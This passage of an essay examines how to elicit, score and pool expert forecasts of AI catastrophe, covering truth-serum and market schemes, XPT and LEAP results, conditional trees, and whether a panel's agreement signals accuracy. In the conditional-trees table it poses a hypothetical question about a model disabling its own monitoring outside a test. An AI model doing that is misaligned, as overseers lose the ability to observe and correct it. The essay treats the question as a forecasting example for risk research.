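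The formal model in Karger and colleagues' paper avoids this result, partly because its forecasters care about the truth for its own sake. Let α be how much they care and π the size of the prize for matching. Let w be the weight that an honest forecaster gives to her own evidence rather than to the published figure. If everyone answers in the way that serves them best, the weight they actually give their own evidence is

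αw/(α + π(1 − w)).

In the example, w is one half. If α and π are equal, the weight falls to a third and she reports about 2.2%. If she cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, the weight falls to an eleventh and she reports about 1.2%. The paper's forecasters start with no shared opinion, so w is 1, the formula gives a weight of 1, and they report everything they know. In that model, a larger prize only leads to more research. Where a well-known estimate exists, as it does for AI risk, a larger prize also leads people to hold back more of what they find.

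Laziness and cheating are easier to deal with. Karger and colleagues suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having outside judges rate forecasters' written reasons. To stop friends on different teams from coordinating, organisers can keep membership anonymous or score people against several teams.

### Three alternatives

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify, and concluded that he couldn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The evidence for them is thin, and most are so complicated that participants don't understand what they are being rewarded for. Three of the methods could apply to AI risk.

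| Method | What determines a forecaster's score | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | Whether her answer is more common than people predicted, and how well she predicted everyone's answers | Everyone started from the same beliefs |
| Proxy scoring | Distance from the crowd's combined forecast | The crowd is closer to the truth than she is |
| Self-resolving market | Whether she moved the price towards its final value | Everyone started from the same beliefs and adds independent evidence |

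In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an opinion and predicts how others will answer. Suppose the question is whether the chance of an AI catastrophe exceeds 1%. If 40% of people say yes, but people on average predicted 20%, "yes" is surprisingly common and scores ln(40/20) = 0.69. "No" scores ln(60/80) = −0.29. The method encourages honesty because people take their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes "yes" will expect more people to say yes than the others predict, so she expects her true opinion to score well.

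This reasoning fails if people started from different beliefs, and Lehmann notes that public data often show they did. AI sceptics and people who worry about AI almost certainly did. The experiments are also less informative than they look, because most told participants that honesty would maximise their earnings without explaining how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one study, 81% of students said they would vote for a donation when the vote was hypothetical, but only 40% voted for it when the vote was real. When students in the hypothetical vote were given the assurance about honesty, the figure fell to 66%.

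People who understand such payments may exploit them. In a test of peer prediction, a simpler method related to the truth serum, players in a repeated game soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. Players paid a flat fee were more honest. Coordination was easy in this game and telling the truth took no effort, so a panel with a hard question might behave better.

Proxy scoring replaces the missing outcome with the crowd's forecast. This can be an advantage, because a single outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose the event's true probability, q, is 30%, and two forecasters say 30% and 50%. The worse forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time. A crowd forecast below 40% always ranks the two correctly. If the crowd's bias puts its forecast at 45%, the ranking is always wrong, and adding questions with the same bias won't correct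 it.

Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues on forecasting low-probability events, the kind of forecasting closest to AI risk. Forecasts were significantly more accurate with proxy scoring than with no incentive, and about as accurate as with Brier scoring.

The self-resolving market comes from Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own. After each forecast there is a small chance that the market closes. The last forecast, r, then stands in for the truth. A forecaster who moved the estimate from p₀ to p earns

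r ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

A forecaster who raised the estimate from 2% to 5% earns 0.026 if the market closes at 6% and loses 0.012 if it closes at 2%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so no one earns anything when everyone copies, which is an improvement on the three-person game.

The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead. Otherwise, someone near the end could gain by exaggerating, because the final forecaster would see her answer and take it seriously. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough people with independent evidence come between each scored forecaster and the last one, since their evidence outweighs any attempt to mislead.

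The market pays out when it closes, so the payments don't depend on humanity surviving until 2100. But the assumption that traders have independent evidence fits AI risk poorly. If 50 traders all rely on the same two reports, the last one knows hardly more than the first. Srinivasan and colleagues list empirical tests as the most important next step.

*Mantic Monday 11/15* suggests a chain of ordinary markets instead. Traders today would bet on a second market's price in five years, traders in that market would bet on a third market's price five years later, and so on until traders in 2095 bet on what happens in 2100. Each trader waits only five years for her money, and the real outcome still determines the final payment. But the chain fails for extinction, because the price in the last market would be too low, as it would be in any market on extinction, and earlier traders would expect that.

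### Do peer scores identify good forecasters?

Scores based on other people's forecasts could also help an organiser decide whom to recruit. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that an organiser might otherwise need more than 100 questions that resolve soon to measure skill reliably. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) shows that similarity to peers can identify talented forecasters before any question resolves.

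Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, asked participants to give their own forecasts, then to predict what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. People who predicted others' forecasts well also tended to forecast accurately themselves. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a study of 894 participants in which comparing forecasts with those of peers measured skill more efficiently than comparing them with outcomes.

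A one-hour test may be even more practical. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes one that combines real forecasting questions with tasks on skills such as using base rates and updating on evidence. Scores on the test explain 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy across many kinds of events (a correlation of about 0.87). The top fifth of test-takers were about as accurate as established superforecasters. However, a third of the superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile, so recruiting only the top quarter would exclude many excellent forecasters.

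All these studies tested how accurate the measures were on questions whose answers became known. Peer scores work on those questions because the crowd is usually close to the truth. The crowd may be far off on AI risk, in which case the same scores could favor the forecasters who most closely share its mistakes.

An organiser can reduce the damage by asking each member for her own estimate of the risk and a prediction of the other group's median. The organiser pays for accurate predictions and pools only the estimates. Members then have an incentive to study the question and the other group's arguments, and no financial reason to distort their own estimates. They also have no financial reason to make those estimates accurate, so the organiser still depends on their wanting to be right.

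In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues propose using the same approach for judgments about which explanations are insightful and which short-run questions are informative. They acknowledge that the information gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

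## Estimating bias from related questions that do resolve

Peer scores can't reveal a mistake that the whole panel makes, because the peers make it too. Only outcomes can, and the outcome of an AI catastrophe question won't be known in time. An organiser can instead compare the panel's forecasts with outcomes on related questions that resolve sooner, such as how well AI systems will do on a programming test next year, and consider whether its mistakes on those questions are evidence of its mistakes on questions about 2100.

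### Borrowing outcomes

The organiser first writes short-term questions related to the long-term one. For AI catastrophe, they might ask about test scores, the revenue of AI companies, or whether a developer will report that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The panel answers these at the same time as the long-term question, so the same people answer both with the same beliefs. When the outcomes are known, the organiser compares the panel's average forecast with how often the events happened.

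Say a panel gives 20 events an average chance of 30%, and ten of them happen, so the panel was 20 points too low. If the outcomes are independent, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 11 points, and a 20-point gap suggests bias. But questions about AI progress tend to come out the same way, since one strong new model can beat expectations on all of them. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.3, the 20 questions carry about as much information as three independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of forecasters applied to questions. The standard error is then 29 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

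The harder step is deciding how far the result carries over. Let b be the amount, in natural log-odds, by which the panel's short-term answers were too low, and let λ be the share of that error that also affects its long-term answer. The corrected long-term estimate, in log-odds, is

pooled estimate + λb.

The five-member panel's geometric mean of odds was 2.7%. If its short-term answers were too low by 1 unit, which is a factor of 2.7 in odds, the correction depends on λ as follows:

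| λ | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 6.9% |

A negative λ would mean that people who are too cautious about AI progress are too alarmed about its dangers. The organiser can estimate b from resolved questions, but measuring λ would also require long-term questions that have resolved. The organiser therefore has to argue for a value of λ, and people who disagree about AI risk will probably disagree about λ too.

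### Cooke's method

Resolved questions can also determine how much weight each panellist gets. The best-known method is the "classical model" that the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Risk analysts have since used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions.

Each expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a list of quantities. Some of these are test questions, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 test questions, that means about 1, 9, 9 and 1. Let N be the number of test questions, s₁ to s₄ the shares the expert got, and p₁ to p₄ the ideal shares. Her mismatch is

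2N × (s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)).

Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. The organiser calculates it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores 0.97. An expert who keeps guessing too low, with counts of 0, 2, 12 and 6, scores about 0.00005.

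Anyone can be calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores experts on how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration falls below a cutoff. The organiser usually sets the cutoff at the level where the weighted panel does best on the test questions. Critics have complained that many evaluations of the method reuse the questions that set the weights, which makes it look better than it is. Tests on held-back questions still tended to favour it, though by less.

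Cooke's method needs quantities for which experts can give percentiles, so it suits AI revenue or test scores better than the chance of a catastrophe. An organiser who used the weights for catastrophe estimates would be assuming that the same people are good at both. Weighting can't move the panel's estimate outside the range of its members' answers. If everyone guesses too low, the method favours whoever is closest, but the result is still too low. Because calibration scores fall steeply, one or two experts often get nearly all the weight, which loses most of the noise reduction from having a panel.

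### The XPT questions that have resolved

The organisers of the XPT wanted to know whether they could use forecasters' short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects that included biological weapons, nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the forecasts for all 38.

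Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
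| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives a product about 65 times as large for the experts as for the superforecasters. The results favour the experts by that much only if the four outcomes were independent. If all four reflect a single surprise about language models, the evidence is about as strong as that from one typical question, which favours the experts by a factor of about three.

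Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. An organiser who had noticed only the AI results and shifted the panel's forecasts towards faster progress for every new technology would have made the climate forecasts worse.

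Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate, and may have beaten the no-change formula but not the trend.

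The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow trends, which continued. People who expect little to change score well on such questions, so high scores are poor evidence that someone can predict major changes.

The review also found that correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. There could still be a modest link, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. If skill explained 30% of the variance in scores and luck the rest, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would shrink to about 0.11, which is hard to detect among 169 people. For now, though, the XPT gives an organiser no reason to move the panel's risk estimate towards that of its most accurate members.

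Other XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### LEAP and the programming test

The institute now collects such evidence through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in 2025. Every month, AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters answer a new set of questions about AI. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between the experts makes up about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half is each expert's stated uncertainty about her own answer, which would remain even if they all agreed.

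In late 2025, the panel forecast the top AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from international programming contests. When researchers introduced the benchmark, the best model solved none of the hard problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" AI progress.

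The forecast was certainly too low, because the question will resolve at 33% or more whatever later models do. It is less clear how much the forecast reveals about the experts' beliefs, because the hard set had only 15 problems, as a comment published with the results points out. A score of 14% means about two problems solved, and 33% means five. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems that some model had solved only from three to five.

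Luck could account for part of the gap. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models tried, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one solved five or more would be about 39%. The question asked for the best score of any model, so a careful forecaster would have allowed for a lucky high score. Still, an expert who correctly judged how capable the models were could have mispredicted the score.

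The XPT's underestimates make luck a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because the two panels erred in the same direction in different years and on different tests. If the error extends to longer-term forecasts, the panel's dates for artificial general intelligence are too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

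That question will resolve according to the panellists' own opinion, so it is unsuitable for estimating their bias. An earlier question had the same feature. It asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid AI progress had happened, and the average expert expects 23% to say so. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, then corrected the wording after readers complained in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A misconception that the panel still holds in 2030 would affect both the forecast and the answer, so the organiser would see no error.

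### A panel that was mostly right about 2025

Not every panel has underestimated AI. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a survey of 421 people whom the newsletter AI Digest recruited mainly from its own followers. Half expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

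| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
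| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On the five tests, the panel was nearly exact twice, too low twice and too high once, so applying a correction from the XPT would have made some of its best forecasts worse. Bias depends on who is on the panel, so an organiser has to measure it again for each new one.

The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, and the survey itself caused some of the error. It listed the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using old data for OpenAI, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the result but still far short, because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

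The survey gives little reason to trust these forecasters' estimates of catastrophe just because they were worried about AI and did well on the tests. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, and the later group was slightly but not significantly more accurate. As in the XPT, accuracy over a year or so didn't show which long-term beliefs were right.

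### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Evidence that people can forecast decades ahead would make it more reasonable to apply results from resolved questions to forecasts for 2100. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined some of the few long-range forecasts old enough to check. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances of events within 5, 10 and 25 years, including which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. The researchers chose things that change slowly and rarely to give the forecasters a "sporting chance".

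*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a discussion of the results, gives accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the forecasters gave a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random event that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the hardest nuclear proliferation task, the 25-year forecast, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast. Everyone did worse on borders, scoring 0.86 on the easiest task, the 5-year forecasts, and at least 0.75 on the rest. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the scores were high partly because the questions were easy and partly because the professionals were unusually gifted.

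Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists did better than generalists on proliferation but not on borders, and that accuracy declined faster on topics where specialists had no short-term advantage. AI risk could resemble either case. Experts had no real advantage on the resolved XPT questions as a whole, as with borders, but they did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions.

The AUC also doesn't measure bias, which is the error this procedure is meant to find. One forecaster might give 2% to a country that later builds a bomb and 1% to one that doesn't, while another gives them 60% and 30%. Both rank the countries correctly and get the same AUC, although one of them must be badly biased. The study is good evidence that specialists' forecasts can contain information about events 25 years away, and it suggests that a panel could rank AI dangers usefully. It doesn't show whether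 the panel's probabilities are too high or too low overall. Forecasters in 1988 also knew which countries had nuclear programmes and how rarely countries had built weapons, whereas AI changes quickly and has no record of catastrophes.

### Speed and danger

The resolved questions suggest that many panels underestimate how fast AI improves, but the organiser wants to know how dangerous it is. Write the risk of catastrophe by 2100 as

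T × D,

where T is the chance that advanced AI arrives in time to cause one and D is the chance of a catastrophe if it does. Test scores and revenue are mainly evidence about T, which can't go above 100%. If a forecaster put T at 20%, learning that she had underestimated AI progress could raise her estimate of the risk at most fivefold. If she put it at 80%, the most it could rise is by a quarter.

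The sceptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. With that figure as T and the estimates of existential catastrophe from the institute's summary of the project, the largest possible correction would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to about 0.13%, still far below the concerned group's 20%. The correction could be larger for the XPT's superforecasters, but even when the organisers told them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, their median extinction estimate stayed far below the AI experts'.

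Speed may also affect D. If AI improves quickly, researchers and governments have less time to make it safe, so a panel that underestimated progress may also have underestimated the danger. But rapid progress could also reduce the danger, since it may cause alarming accidents early and so bring stricter rules sooner. Both arguments concern λ, but neither determines its value.

Short-term questions about harm or safeguards would be better evidence about D than test scores. The AI Digest survey included one, on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Many respondents had doubted that models would give much help to people without expert knowledge. The result suggests that this panel underestimated at least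 one danger, though this was a single yes-or-no question and OpenAI was rating its own product.

### Conditional trees

An organiser can ask forecasters beforehand how much each result would change their minds, instead of arguing about λ after the results come in. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method for finding useful short-term questions. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from an early question and branches according to its answer. Each branch shows the forecaster's probability for the next question, and each path ends with her estimate for the long-term one.

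Take a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and two early questions that she might include:

| | Chance of yes | Her estimate if yes | Her estimate if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a leading model pass a certain test? | 50% | 6% | 4% |
| Will a model disable its own monitoring outside a test? | 5% | 24% | 4% |

Both rows average to 5%, as the expected-evidence rule requires. To compare the questions, the organiser can calculate how much the forecaster expects learning each answer to improve her Brier score on the long-term question. If her probabilities are right, this improvement equals the variance of her updated estimates. In squared percentage points, that is 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 1² = 1 for the test and 0.05 × 19² + 0.95 × 1² = 19 for the monitoring question. By this measure, the monitoring question is 19 times as informative, even though she is nearly sure the answer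 will be no.

The institute tried the method between May 2022 and October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The long-term question, taken from Metaculus, was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewers asked the experts which early events would change their minds, and superforecasters then estimated how much each event would change their own estimates. McCaslin and colleagues found that the experts' questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The institute published the four most informative questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series where users can forecast each question and then estimate the long-term risk if the answer is yes and if it is no.

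Because those answers are published, a forecaster who has said that a finding would raise her estimate tenfold can't easily dismiss it when it comes, and an organiser can check whether she changes her estimate as she said she would. The early outcomes also show whether the panel gave accurate probabilities for the first branches.

The estimates at the ends of the branches are never scored. If a model does disable its own monitoring, the forecaster in the table can raise her estimate to 24% as promised, but nobody will know whether 24% was right. The comparison between questions has the same weakness, because it measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds. Someone with a firm but mistaken view of AI will rate every early question as uninformative, so no result in her tree could correct her.

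## Judging whether agreement means accuracy

Most people who use an AI risk estimate didn't help produce it. A civil servant may receive a single percentage and a note that the forecasters largely agreed. She can't compare the number with an outcome, so their agreement may be the only sign of quality she has.

Suppose two invented panels estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100:

| | Tight panel | Wide panel |
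|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1.5% | 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 28% |
| Mean | 1% | 12% |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 points | 9.1 points |
| Error of the mean if q is 10% | 9 points | 2 points |
| Error of the mean if q is 1% | 0 points | 11 points |

The wide panel's mean is closer to q, the best-informed probability, whenever q is above 6.5%, but the ten answers don't show whether it is.

If q is 10%, the members of the two panels are about equally wrong, with an average squared error of 81 in the tight panel and 88 in the wide one. The wide panel's mean is much better only because its members err in both directions. Someone who treated the tight panel's answers as five independent measurements would calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 1.4%, far below 10%. But that calculation assumes the members share no error, which their agreement can't establish.

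### Agreement as evidence

Agreement can still be evidence that a panel is right, and its strength depends on how often right panels agree compared with wrong ones. Suppose a panel is right if its pooled estimate is within a factor of two of q, and agrees if its highest answer is at most three times its lowest. If right panels agree 80% of the time and wrong panels 10% of the time, agreement is eight times as likely from a right panel. This likelihood ratio multiplies the odds that the panel is right, so a reader who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 8 to 1, or 89%.

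Wrong panels agree more often if their members rely on the same sources. In the table, right panels agree 80% of the time, and the rate for wrong panels varies.

| How often wrong panels agree | Likelihood ratio | Chance the panel is right, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 89% | 67% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 73% | 40% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 57% | 25% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 20% |

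Nobody knows how often right and wrong panels agree on questions about 2100, but the organiser's choices affect these frequencies. Recruiting from several communities and collecting answers privately make a wrong panel less likely to agree by accident, so agreement is stronger evidence that the panel is right.

The ratio can even fall below 1. When there is little evidence, careful people who work separately tend to give different answers, so even a panel that is right may rarely agree. If panels that are right agree 40% of the time and panels that are wrong agree 60% of the time, agreement lowers the chance that a panel is right from 50% to 40%. This could well apply to AI risk. After months of work, the middle half of the estimates from the XPT's AI experts still ranged from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100. If a new panel of similar people all answered between 2% and 4%, a reader should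 first ask whether they had all read the same sources.

A second panel that agrees with the first is strong evidence only if it worked independently. With a likelihood ratio of 8 for each, two independent panels would raise the reader's probability from 50% to 98%. But the second panel may agree only because it saw the first one's number. titotal describes how a prominent thinker might casually suggest 5% for some new danger, other thinkers might stay close to that figure, and everyone else might then defer to the apparent consensus. If the first figure had been 0.1%, that could have become the moderate view instead. Reciprocal scoring would give panels more reason to stay close to a published number.

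### Agreement that came without accuracy

Experiments on questions with known answers show that agreement can easily grow while a group's combined answer hardly improves. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered each question five times. Between rounds, students saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual estimates, depending on the question. They earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers, and nothing for agreeing.

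When students saw other people's estimates, their answers converged sharply and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The researchers also scored how central the truth was among the 12 answers, from 0 when it lay outside the whole range to 6 when it lay between the two middle answers. Seeing others' estimates lowered this score by about one point, so someone who assumed that the truth lay somewhere in the middle of the group's answers would have been misled more often after the students had influenced each other.

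Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. They suspect this was an accident of the questions they chose. Most students had guessed too low, but a few huge guesses had pulled the average far above the truth, so moving towards the average took most students in the right direction. For the murders question, the true number was 198, the plain average of the first answers was 838 and their geometric mean was 174.

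The same mechanism could move an AI risk estimate without any new evidence. The panel that answered 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40% has a pooled estimate of 2.7%, using the geometric mean of odds. If the organiser shows the members their arithmetic mean of 10.6% and each moves halfway towards it in log-odds, the pooled estimate rises to 5.4%. If she shows them their median of 2% instead, it falls to 2.3%. In both cases, the spread in log-odds halves.

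The psychologist Simon Farrell objected that the students' individual answers had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agree and explain the improvement with the error equation: if the variance of a group's answers shrinks while its collective error stays the same, the individuals must get closer to the truth on average. Each student was therefore right to copy the others, and earned more by doing so. But an outsider who wanted the group's combined answer gained almost nothing, and saw a narrower range of answers, often with the truth near its edge.

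A Delphi panel's final consensus provides no evidence of accuracy if the organiser keeps running rounds until the members agree. A panel that is wrong will then end in agreement as surely as one that is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Delphi groups have a good record in experiments, which is evidence for the method, but a reader would have that evidence whether or not a particular panel agreed. She can learn more from the first-round answers and the reasons members gave for changing them.

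### When discussion helped

In other experiments, discussion made people more accurate. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, asked students 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building. Some students answered twice on their own. Others answered, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and answered again. Discussion significantly improved the answers to 12 of the 16 questions, while the second answers of students who worked alone were no better than their first.

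The students who knew least changed their answers most, and on most questions the best-informed students changed theirs least. This probably explains much of the benefit, since the group moved towards the people who knew something. On AI extinction, people who hold firm may be stubborn rather than well informed.

Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed the Zurich data with their own measure of accuracy and found a benefit there too. However, their main tests compare the errors of individuals, which can shrink just because answers converge, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Their data also include a case where answers converged without becoming more accurate. When they asked what percentage of Americans have a pet, discussion cut the standard deviation of the answers from 18 points to 11 among students paid for their own accuracy, but the typical error rose from 23 points to 25.

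The most encouraging result comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), in which a live audience of 5,180 people answered questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute to reach a consensus on each of four questions, and finally answered alone again. The average of just four groups' consensus answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Convergence can't explain this improvement, because the comparison is between two averages. Having a second try doesn't explain it either, since that reduced the error by less than 3% on questions people hadn't discussed.

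Debate brought the estimates within each group closer together but pushed the groups further apart. Averaging the estimates of people from different groups therefore gave a 26% lower error than averaging those of the same number of people from fewer groups. An organiser of an AI risk panel could copy this design by running several small groups that never meet each other. A reader would then learn more from the disagreement between groups than from the agreement within them.

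*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an online experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved when influence was spread evenly and got worse when it was concentrated in a few people.

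Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether a group does better with equal influence or one influential member depends on the first answers. If a few people give extremely high answers, they distort the plain average, and the group can do better by following one influential member, who is unlikely to be an outlier. If the first answers are more evenly spread, equal influence works better. An organiser can check how the answers are spread without knowing any outcomes. But the experiments all asked for quantities with a true value, and an organiser can probably get much of the same protection by pooling with a median.

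Discussion may help panels of language models less than panels of people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper from October 2026, reports this difference for weaker models.

### The dispute over using the numbers in policy

Some critics think AI extinction estimates would be unfit for policy however carefully they were collected. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

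A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can also reason from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts and some physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but AI has no comparable theory. So she has to rely on her own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and point to the XPT, where the estimates of the top quarter of AI experts and the bottom quarter of superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100. They read the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

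They argue that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. The numbers can also do harm in a cost-benefit calculation, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development.

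They also argue that forecasters' records on other questions can't identify those who exaggerate rare dangers. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and so does G, except that G never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get the better log score. This overstates the difficulty, because F and G answer different questions in their example, and most of those questions aren't about rare events. If both answer the same questions, all with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, G loses an average of 0.0025 per question and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.05. F then comes out ahead 95% of the time after (1.645 × 0.05/0.0025)² questions, or about 1,100. A large tournament on rare events could include that many questions and reveal a general habit of exaggeration, though a forecaster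 with no such habit could still be wrong about AI.

Defenders of forecasting reply that policymakers will act on some belief about the risk whether or not anyone states it as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk, which is a probability judgment in words. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates first. That is a reasonable rule for a government, but it favours inaction, which also has risks.

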